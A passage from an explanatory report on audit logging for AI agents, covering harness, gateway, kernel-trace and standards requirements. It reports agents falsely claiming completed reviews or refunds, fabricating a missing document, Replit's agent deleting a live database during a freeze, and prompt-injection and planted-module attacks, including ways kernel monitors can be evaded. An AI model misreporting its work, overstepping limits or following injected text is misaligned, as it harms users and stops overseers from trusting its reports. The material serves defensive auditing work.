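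| A recorder on attested hardware | What a gateway records, with proof of which program recorded it | Anything that bypasses it, and whether its input is true | Someone who steals the attestation key or defeats the hardware's protection |
| The outside service | The request it received and what it did in response | Blocked attempts, local actions, purpose, and often which agent asked | The service's staff, or an intruder there |

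The order can change depending on who runs each logging system. For instance, a gateway run by another company is more independent of the shop than a kernel trace on the shop's own machine.

### The model's own account

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent also stated, incorrectly, that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work, although Fortune describes him as recovering the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that included database changes.

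Replit's chief executive confirmed the agent's account of the deletion. Lemkin therefore had one true statement and one false one from the same source, and he could tell them apart only by checking. The agent also said it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. An investigator could look for the empty queries in a database log but could not confirm the panic from any log.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how often agents misreport their work. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the tool calls in the transcript. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed a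 complete review, and in another 27 percent it didn't mention the gap.

These false claims also hid missed defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, while runs that opened every file missed 32 percent. The study used only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general.

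An agent can also claim to have changed something when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and checked the final state of the database. In one example, an airline agent confirmed a $686 refund that the database had no record of. Such false claims made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the retail tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks discourage false reports, although the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

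Asking a second model to read the conversation is less reliable than checking the database. Advani tested five models as judges, using several sets of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83.

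Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In about 23 percent of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That figure is a share of episodes, not sessions, and it excludes false reports that no developer noticed.

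The agent may even create false evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that failed to obtain a document, wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were genuine. A user who checked whether the file existed would be reassured, but the execution log contained the failed steps.

That paper calls the behaviour deception. *MCAIR* (2026) defines false completion reports more cautiously, as a mismatch between the report and the recorded actions, and doesn't treat the mismatch as proof of intent. This definition suits an audit better because an investigator can demonstrate the mismatch from the log.

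### What the harness leaves out

The harness's record is a valuable check on the model's account, even though both come from the agent's own side. Smyth and colleagues could tell that claims of a complete review were false only because the transcripts contained the tool calls. But a harness records the command it starts, and a command can do far more than its text shows.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a planted file. Python programs often load standard modules, which are files of ready-made code, and Python may look for them in the working folder first. The researchers put a file with a standard module's name in that folder and gave agents an unrelated data-processing task. When a program loaded the planted file, the file ran harmless test code and then passed control to the real module, so the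 task continued normally.

The test code ran in 62 of 90 trials with 15 models. In 45 of the trials, the planted file replaced a module that other libraries usually load in the background. Agents asked for that module by name in only 8 of those 45, yet the code ran in 39. A harness could have recorded every command in those trials exactly and still had no entry for the planted code.

A vendor's product log can also have gaps. Microsoft 365 Copilot reads and summarises a company's documents, and heise online's *AI assistant* explains that each reading should appear in the company's audit log. In the security company Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a researcher describes discovering in July 2025 that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without logging the access.

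According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, but reportedly chose not to notify customers. A few days later, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) reported that the records now included the files Copilot had consulted.

A company investigating a leak from before the fix could have searched its audit log, found no record of access to a document, and wrongly concluded that nobody had read it. A hash chain on the log would not have prevented this mistake. The lack of notice made the problem worse, because an investigator who doesn't know about a gap has no reason to allow for it.

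### Gateways and the purpose of a request

A gateway is harder to bypass than a recorder inside the harness if only the gateway holds the credentials for the outside service. The agent's script might still reach the payment service over the internet, but it couldn't log in. Without this restriction, the gateway records only the requests that the agent sends through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit for Agent Flight Recorder, listing completeness as an explicit non-goal. Checking the log alone can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder.

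Even a complete list of requests doesn't show why the agent made them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that a developer asks to summarise problem reports about a software project. One report contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. The log contains only tool calls that look legitimate.

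A network gateway would record even less of this attack. It could capture the outgoing request with the credentials, but not the deletion, which happened on the developer's machine. It also couldn't show that the request came from a stranger's text rather than the developer's instructions.

A valid credential doesn't show that an action was legitimate, because the inputs behind the action also matter, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* emphasises. In the refund case, the gateway could confirm that complaints/7 used the shop's key, but the complaint that led to the refund might have contained hidden instructions from a fraudster.

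### Tracing in the kernel

Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs or make network connections. On Linux, a feature called eBPF can run small monitoring programs inside the kernel when a program does any of these things. These monitors can therefore record what a script started by the agent does, even if the script bypasses the harness's recorder.

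*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the boundary monitor mentioned at the start, uses eBPF to connect a model's responses with what then happens on the machine. It links the two by tracing which program started which, looking for activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and matching details such as filenames. In one test, hidden text on a web page led an agent to send a list of the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the page request to the transmission.

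This matching fails when an agent arranges for something to happen later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to the system's hourly schedule. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to an attacker. The agent didn't start the scheduler, and the delay is far too long for matching by time.

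AgentLoupe therefore attaches a label to each exchange with the model and passes it along inside the kernel:

1. The program that receives the model's response gets the label, as does any program it starts.
2. When a labelled program writes a file, the file gets the label too.
3. When another program later opens or runs that file, it inherits the label.

In the scheduler test, the label linked the attacker's connection to the exchange that had produced the script. An accurate harness log would have contained the agent's command to install the script, but not the connection an hour later.

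Both teams measured how much longer three coding tasks took with tracing. Bao and colleagues also tested AgentSight on their own machine.

| Task | AgentSight, per Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, per Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, per Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

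The first column averages only three runs and the others five, and an agent's running time varies between runs. The small differences may therefore mean little, but the overhead seems low enough for many uses.

Kernel tracing has weaknesses as evidence. Programs normally encrypt network traffic before it reaches the kernel, so both tools also place probes in common encryption libraries to read the text first. A program with its own encryption code could avoid those probes, and the trace would then show a connection to the payment service but not the 400 dollars. Labels can also spread too far or get lost, and Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often either happens.

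An agent or intruder that gains administrator rights can remove the monitoring probes, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in calling the boundaries they monitor tamper-proof. The tools also pass events through memory before storing them, and they let an action proceed without waiting for its record to reach disk. A kernel trace can therefore supplement a write-ahead record but can't replace it.

### Attested recorders and outside services

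A shop could run its gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor computes a hash of the program's code and signs it. Through this process, called remote attestation, an insurer can compare the signed hash with that of a published version of the gateway to confirm that the shop was running the unmodified program.

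Bindschaedler and colleagues propose attested gateways as future work. They expect attestation to make bypassing harder, but warn that someone could steal the attestation key or find a route outside the protected area. The insurer also needs to know that all refunds went through the attested gateway. One solution would be for the payment service to accept only requests signed with a key that never leaves the protected area. Even then, the gateway would record a false reason for a refund if the harness supplied one.

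The payment service's record is stronger evidence of what happened to the money, because the shop can't write to it. But the service may have an interest in a dispute, for example if it paid twice because of a fault in its software. Some of its record also comes from the agent. If the refund carries the note "item arrived damaged", the service can confirm that it received the note, but not that the item was damaged.

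A log's independence also depends on who controls the systems involved. When Copilot read a document stored in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft operated the assistant, the document store and the audit log, even though they looked like three separate systems to the customer.

### What two independent records can establish

Comparing the shop's log with the payment service's record allows stronger conclusions than either does alone:

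| Shop's log | Payment service's record | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pending record | Matching refund | The refund happened |
| Pending record | No refund | The request was never sent, got lost, was refused or is still on its way |
| No record | Refund | The recorder was bypassed or failed, or the record was lost or removed |
| No record | No refund | Probably no refund, unless both records are incomplete |

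A match is strong evidence because it can mislead only if both records are wrong in the same way. Suppose one in 100 of the shop's entries is false, and one in 1,000 of the service's. If the errors are unrelated, both entries will be false for only one refund in 100,000, and they will agree on false details even less often.

This calculation fails if the errors have a common cause. An intruder who controls the machine that runs both the harness and the gateway can write the same false refund to both logs. Two records are independent only if no single person, credential or fault could corrupt both.

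The planted-file experiment shows the benefit of a second record. Yang and colleagues logged every command and ran a separate file monitor outside the agent's environment. They counted the test code as having run only when both sources confirmed it. Of the 62 final reports in those trials, 49 didn't mention the security problem and three denied that the code had run. For one of those three, the independent logs showed 19 executions.

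The final files were also an unreliable record of whether the test code had run. The code left a marker file each time it ran, but in 10 trials the agent later deleted or overwrote it. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been, so a check of the final files alone wrongly counted an execution.

Matching two records also gives a rough estimate of how many actions both missed. Suppose a harness log and a kernel trace have m file changes in common, while a further a changes appear only in the harness log and b only in the kernel trace. Let x be the number that appear in neither. If the two recorders miss changes independently, the kernel trace should catch the same share of the changes that the harness missed as of those it recorded:

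> b / (b + x) = m / (m + a), so x = ab / m

With 940 changes in both records, 10 only in the harness log and 40 only in the kernel trace, the estimated number missing from both, x, is about 0.4, so the two together probably missed at most a few changes. But the estimate will be too low if changes that escape one recorder also tend to escape the other, as they would if an intruder deliberately avoided both.

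### What only the agent's side can record

Despite these limits, an investigator still needs the agent's own log, because it may be the only record of what an action was for. Bao and colleagues point out that adding an entry to a machine's schedule can be harmless or malicious depending on the request behind it. In the refund case, the payment service's records show that it paid 400 dollars on order 6120, but not that the agent was answering a complaint about a different order.

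The manager's approval, the 500-dollar limit and the version of the rules in force also exist on the shop's side, which makes them easy to forge. To reduce that risk, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver cryptographically sign the specific action. If the manager signs "refund 400 dollars on order 6120" with a key that neither the agent nor the harness holds, an investigator can check the approval without trusting the harness.

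An outside service has no record of requests that never reached it, such as a 5,000-dollar refund that the agent attempted and the harness refused. A series of refused attempts may be the earliest sign that someone is manipulating the agent. The harness should therefore record refusals as carefully as completed actions, with a status that distinguishes them from pending records.

### The minimum separation

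If the harness keeps its log in an ordinary file and runs the agent's commands under the same user account, any of those commands can change the log. A log inside the database that Replit's agent deleted might have disappeared with the data. Repairs can destroy evidence too. The rollback that The Stack described reverted the conversation with the agent along with the database, so it could erase part of the record of what went wrong.

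Two rules follow from this:

- The agent's credentials may add entries to the log but not alter or delete them.
- A copy of each entry leaves the machine at once, for storage that neither the agent nor a rollback can change.

Neither restricting deletion nor sending copies off the machine at once is enough alone. If the log stays on the machine, an intruder with administrator rights can remove the restriction and delete the entries. If the agent's credentials allow it to delete the copies, moving them off the machine achieves little. For risky actions, the copy should leave the machine before the action, since the action itself might give an intruder control.

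The permission to add entries also needs limits. The storage service should assign each entry's record number, arrival time and writer identity, because an agent that chooses these could backdate an entry or write under another agent's name. The agent's scripts should run under an account that can't write to the log, because a script could otherwise add a false approval. LogAct tries to prevent this by giving each component permission for only certain types of entry. The storage service should also limit how much one agent can write, so that it can't bury important entries or fill the disk.

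These rules protect old entries from the agent, but they don't guarantee that new entries are true, especially after an intruder has taken over the harness, or that every action goes through the recorder. For actions that move money or expose private data, the shop should also keep the service's credentials in a gateway and regularly compare its log with the service's records.

### When the operator withholds the log

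The minimum separation doesn't protect the log from the shop, which owns the storage and can give itself any permission. Anchoring doesn't help if the shop refuses to hand over the entries. As the OpenAI investigation showed, the operator may also get to decide what outsiders can examine.

A copy held by someone who doesn't work for the operator, such as an auditor or insurer, gives better protection. The earlier privacy objection applies here too, but encryption can address much of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design encrypts each event's contents with a separate key and leaves details such as the tool's name and the time readable. An auditor interested in three events out of a thousand can ask for the keys to those three, which won't decrypt the rest.

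If an auditor held such a copy of the shop's log, the shop could no longer destroy or replace the entries, but it could still refuse to provide a key. The auditor would then know that a refund call took place at 10:15:30 and that the shop had declined to reveal its contents, so the auditor could ask the payment service about that refund.

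## What laws and standards require of agent logs

The shop may be breaking a rule if it refuses to show its log to the insurer or never kept one, depending on where it operates and what its agent does. Four texts are relevant, and only some are binding. The EU's AI Act is law. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which US federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt voluntarily. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) is a draft international standard, numbered 24970. The fourth text, covered in the last row of the table, is advice from the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes held in Singapore in May 2026.

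| Text | Must actions be logged? | Before they happen? | Must the log resist tampering? | How long must it be kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not stated | Not stated in the logging articles | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes, for events the organisation selects | Not stated | Yes | For a period the organisation sets |
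| Draft ISO/IEC 24970, as summarised in 2025 | Yes, for relevant events | Not mentioned | Secure storage and access controls | As long as regulation or law requires |
| Singapore principle on auditability | Yes, but the text is only advice | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

None of the four tells a company to write the record before the action.

### The EU AI Act

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its daily operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to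 a match, and the people who checked the result. Even the start time doesn't require a write-ahead record, because the software could write both times when the session ends.

The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Refunding damaged goods probably isn't on that list, so these duties may never apply to the shop's complaint agent. They would apply if the shop used an agent to decide which customers could buy on credit.

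Two further articles require companies to keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

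If the harness logs only after each reply, an interrupted payment leaves no record to keep, so these duties don't help. A regulator might argue that such a harness fails Article 12, because an interrupted payment is the kind of event that could reveal a risk. The Act's wording allows this argument but doesn't settle whether it is correct.

These articles of the Act also don't entitle the insurer to see anything. Deployers must cooperate with the competent authorities, but an insurer or a customer's bank isn't one, and would need a contract or a court order to get access.

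None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act, and the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

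### NIST's audit controls

SP 800-53 was written for computer systems in general, but several of its controls fit agents well. An organisation chooses which events to log, and each record must show what happened, when and where it happened, who or what was responsible, and the outcome. It doesn't require separate records for the intention and the outcome, and it lets the organisation decide how long to keep its records.

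If logging fails, the organisation must alert the responsible staff and take whatever further action it has chosen in advance. NIST's examples include overwriting the oldest records, no longer generating new ones and shutting the system down. The first two keep the agent running but lose evidence. Only a shutdown resembles the policy, discussed earlier, of holding back a refund that the harness can't record. A stricter optional control requires a shutdown or reduced operation unless another way of logging is available. Even this doesn't guarantee a write-ahead record for each action, because a harness can have a working log and still write to it only after the reply.

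NIST's control on protecting audit information requires safeguards against unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Optional additions include write-once storage, a copy on a separate system, cryptographic protection, and two-person approval for deletions. The basic control would stop the agent from erasing record 731, but not an administrator whom the shop lets delete records. An organisation worried about its own staff therefore needs some of the additions.

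The non-repudiation control requires evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed an action, so that they can't credibly deny it later. NIST includes it by default only for systems whose failure would have the most serious impact. An agent is a process acting for someone, so the control seems to cover it. But the harness's signature on record 731 wouldn't bind the manager, which is another reason for managers to sign specific approvals, as recommended earlier.

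### The ISO/IEC standard

The vote on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 closed on 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage but was not finished. A related European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to the national standards bodies for comment in May.

According to Smith, the international standard contains most of the technical content, and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the European standard is final and officially recognised, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Following the international standard alone doesn't create this presumption. The iTeh Standards entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which refers to the earlier draft, lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard.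 If that date holds, companies will have less than six months with the published text before the first high-risk duties apply.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the draft that went to the vote, so the final text may differ. Under the draft, systems would log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. After an error, the log would include the failed operation, any retries, the fallback used, and the steps taken to escalate the problem and recover. The list of retries would be especially useful for refunds, because an investigator could check it first for a duplicate payment. The summary doesn't mention a status for operations whose outcome is unknown, or a rule that the record must be written before the action.

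The draft sets no fixed format for entries, so the shop could add pending records and an "unknown" status without departing from it. But two companies could both follow the standard and produce logs that are hard to compare.

### The Singapore principle

The Singapore meeting produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The auditability principle requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during execution and afterwards. Taken literally, this comes closer to requiring write-ahead records than anything in the other three texts, because a log written after each call can't show a call still in progress. But the accompanying practical guidance doesn't include such a requirement.

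Under that guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should make the logs tamper-evident and set up alerts based on them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their logs consistent with one another.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tampering, so a company could satisfy its wording with an ordinary file that any administrator can edit. The discussion behind the principle therefore overstates the EU's requirement when it describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

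### Two proposals for agent records

None of these texts specifies an exact format for an agent's log. Some engineers have proposed formats or rules as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the two described here are individual proposals, not standards. They date from August 2026 and expire in February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces them. Both authors work for companies in the field. One draft's format is already used in commercial software, and the other draft's author has declared a patent interest, on royalty-free terms.

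*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a signed record, called a receipt, for each action an agent attempts. A receipt must contain an identifier, the kind of action, its details, the time, and a true-or-false field called "success". It can also name the agent and the user. The receipts form a hash chain, and an auditor who has the log and a trusted copy of the signer's public key can check everything offline. Sahu lists seven other drafts that propose similar records.

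The signatures prevent someone without the private key from altering a receipt undetected, which a plain hash chain can't do. But the format lacks the changing keys described earlier, so anyone who steals the key can rewrite past receipts as well as forge new ones. The draft acknowledges this weakness, along with the problems of unrecorded actions and truncation.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) proposes signing a record of each decision, whether it allows or refuses the action. Most audit systems create a record when an action happens, so they have no record of an action that someone permitted but that never took place. If the manager approves the 400-dollar refund and the agent never attempts it, a log of completed actions would look the same as if nobody had approved the refund.

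A record of a refused refund proves that the refund didn't happen only if the software that refused it could also block it. If the agent can contact the payment service by another route, the customer may have been paid anyway. The draft requires each record to state whether the software that wrote it also enforces the decision, so that readers can tell how much a refusal proves.

### How each proposal would record the interrupted refund

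Suppose the process died after sending the 400-dollar request and before logging a reply. The two proposals might leave these entries (the layout is invented and leaves out the signatures):

```
Action receipts
  decision   refund 400.00  order=6120   success=true
  approval   A-9107                      success=true
  refund     400.00  order=6120          success=?

Decision records
  allowed    refund 400.00  order=6120   code=k7Qx...  valid=5s
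  entered    state=sending
```

Sahu's format accepts only true or false, not a question mark, so the harness can't write an accurate receipt for the refund until it knows the outcome. Writing "false" in advance would repeat the error described earlier of recording an unknown outcome as a failure. If the harness waits for the reply, the crash leaves only the records of the decision and the approval. An investigator would learn that the manager had approved the refund, but not whether the harness tried to send it.

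The shop could work around this by defining a separate kind of action, such as "refund intended", whose success means only that the harness recorded the intention. The shop should put the pending status in the action's details, which the signature covers. The signature doesn't cover the extra fields that the format allows. The next receipt's fingerprint does, but after a crash a pending record is often the last one in the log. Someone could then change an extra field from "pending" to "cancelled" without breaking any check.

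B's proposal has a rule that suits crashes better. The system must write a record as soon as an action enters a state that others may need to reason about, not when that state ends. If "sending" counts as such a state, the record works like the "sending now" marker described earlier. If no later record follows, a named party is in effect claiming that the refund is still in progress.

That claim is false after a crash. B concedes that a reader can't tell a party that is still working from one that has stopped making progress, and it leaves detecting a dead process to some other mechanism. So the restarted harness still has to record that the old process died.

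| What happened to the refund | Action receipts | Decision records |
|---|---|---|
| A rule refused it | A receipt for the decision, if the shop records decisions | A signed refusal |
| The manager approved it, but the process died before sending | Decision and approval only | A signed permission |
| The process sent it and died before the reply | Decision and approval only | A signed permission and an entry for "sending" |
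| The service paid and the harness logged the reply | A refund receipt with success=true | A signed permission and a record of the outcome |

Like the earlier marker, the entry for "sending" doesn't prove that the request left, and neither proposal shows whether the service paid.

### Proving that the approval came first

B also separates two claims that auditors can easily confuse: that the two sides agree about what happened, and that the approval came before the payment. Matching details in the shop's and the payment service's records show only the first, because the shop might have paid by mistake and then added a backdated approval.

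One remedy is to create an unpredictable code when the decision is made and have the payment service require it before paying. If the service stores the code with the refund, the refund must have happened after the code was created, whatever either clock showed. A long random idempotency key would serve this purpose, but rf-6120-1 would not, because anyone who knew the order number could have guessed it in advance.

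The code must work only once, or a single approval could cover any number of refunds. It also needs an expiry, because the order of events doesn't show the approval's age. B wants the expiry set by a rule fixed beforehand, such as ten times the expected duration, so that nobody can adjust it later to excuse a delay. The rule also has to allow enough time. The draft mentions a measurement in which a deadline cut off about three quarters of long-running work. In an audit, such a deadline would make normal operation look like a series of violations.

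It also matters who creates the code, though the draft doesn't discuss this in detail. A code created by the harness proves only that the harness acted before the payment. For the code to show that the manager acted before the payment, it should come from the manager's own device or from an approval service that the harness doesn't control.

### Personal data and secrets in the log

The privacy objection raised earlier applies to any log that records an action's exact arguments. The entry for an email contains the whole message, and the entry for a command may include a password.

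The proposals disagree about what logs should record. Under the Singapore guidance, logs should include inputs, parameters and reasoning. Sahu recommends recording identifiers, counts and fingerprints instead of prompts, message texts or personal data, because receipts are meant to be kept for years and shared with auditors outside the company. But a restarted harness can't look up or repeat a refund using only a fingerprint of the refund's arguments. Passwords and similar secrets are easier to handle, because the log can identify the credential used without containing it.

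The shop can satisfy both needs by encrypting the exact arguments, storing them outside the log, and putting only their fingerprint in the log. The harness must then flush both before it sends the request. If it flushes only the log entry, a crash could leave a pending record that refers to arguments that were never saved.

### Deletion rights and append-only storage

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data. Exceptions include data the company needs to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. A record of an unresolved 400-dollar refund would probably fall under the exception for legal claims. A record of a refund that everyone agreed on three years ago probably wouldn't, although tax or accounting law might require the shop to keep some of the details.

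For high-risk systems, the GDPR and the AI Act each make an exception for the other. The GDPR lets a company keep data that another law obliges it to keep. The AI Act obliges companies to keep logs for six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, treats the six months as a legal baseline for retention, which seems the natural reading. The six-month rule doesn't justify keeping a customer's data indefinitely, and it doesn't apply to a shop whose agent isn't high-risk.

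Append-only storage becomes a problem once the shop has to delete something. Removing record 731 breaks the hash chain, and a copy on write-once storage can't be removed at all. Sharing the log is also difficult because, according to VDE, the draft ISO/IEC standard allows outside access only if the recipient can guarantee deletion when the logs are no longer needed. An auditor who keeps a copy so that the shop can't delete it would struggle to give that guarantee.

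If the log contains only fingerprints, the shop can delete the content and leave the chain intact. Because someone could guess the details of a refund from a plain fingerprint, as they could a four-digit code, the harness should generate a long random number r for each record, store it with the content m, and log:

> c = H(r, m)

The shop erases r along with m. Without r, nobody can test a guess at m, such as "400 dollars on order 6120", against c, but the chain still shows that nobody has altered the entry.

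This protection also limits investigators. Once the shop deletes r, they can no longer check the refund's details from the payment service against the log, even if the service has kept every detail.

The shop can deal with copies of a record by destroying an encryption key. The harness encrypts each record's content and keeps the key in ordinary storage. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including the auditor's and those in old backups. Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, which also allows selective disclosure. The shop could instead use one key per customer, so that destroying it makes all of that customer's records unreadable.

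Key destruction works only if no copy of the key survives, for instance in a backup of the key store. It also gives anyone who controls the keys a way to destroy evidence. An employee could hide a doubtful refund by deleting its key and claiming that the customer had asked for erasure. The shop should therefore require two people to approve each deletion, and log who requested it, who approved it and which records it affected.

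### Whether this counts as erasure

The GDPR doesn't define erasure or mention destroying keys. Data counts as personal if someone could link it to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. By that test, an encrypted record probably isn't personal data once no copy of its key exists. That could change if a forgotten copy of the key turned up or researchers broke the encryption, and a write-once copy of the record might still exist by then.

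A fingerprint made with a deleted random number seems a stronger case, because the content can't be recovered from it. But log entries usually contain other information. If record 731 still shows order 6120 in readable form, anyone with the order database can find the customer, even after the encrypted content is deleted.

Whether log data counts as personal may also differ between the shop and its auditor. In a 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for the organisation that can reverse the codes but not for a recipient who can't. This may help an auditor who receives only fingerprints and encrypted entries. The ruling doesn't settle whether the shop has erased a customer's data when it destroys a key and keeps the rest.

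### Logs that disappear before anyone looks

Evidence more often disappears because nobody arranged to keep it. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says that when employees have used AI tools without permission, firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company. Those records are frequently gone by the time her team arrives. Some companies search for three days before reporting that they can't find their logs or never stored them.

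The AI Act's six-month retention period would be a considerable improvement on this, but it covers only the logs that the high-risk system itself generates. It may not cover a firewall log or the payment service's own record, which are the independent sources an investigator needs to check the agent's log. If the shop keeps its agent's log for six months but its gateway's log for only 30 days, then only the agent's record of an action will remain after 30 days.

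Six months may also be too short for an action whose outcome is still unknown, since its pending record should survive any trimming of the log. The retention period for these records should start when someone establishes the outcome, not when the harness writes the entry. Staff also need a way to suspend deletion in every relevant log as soon as they suspect an incident. Otherwise, new entries will keep overwriting old ones in the gateway's log while they investigate.
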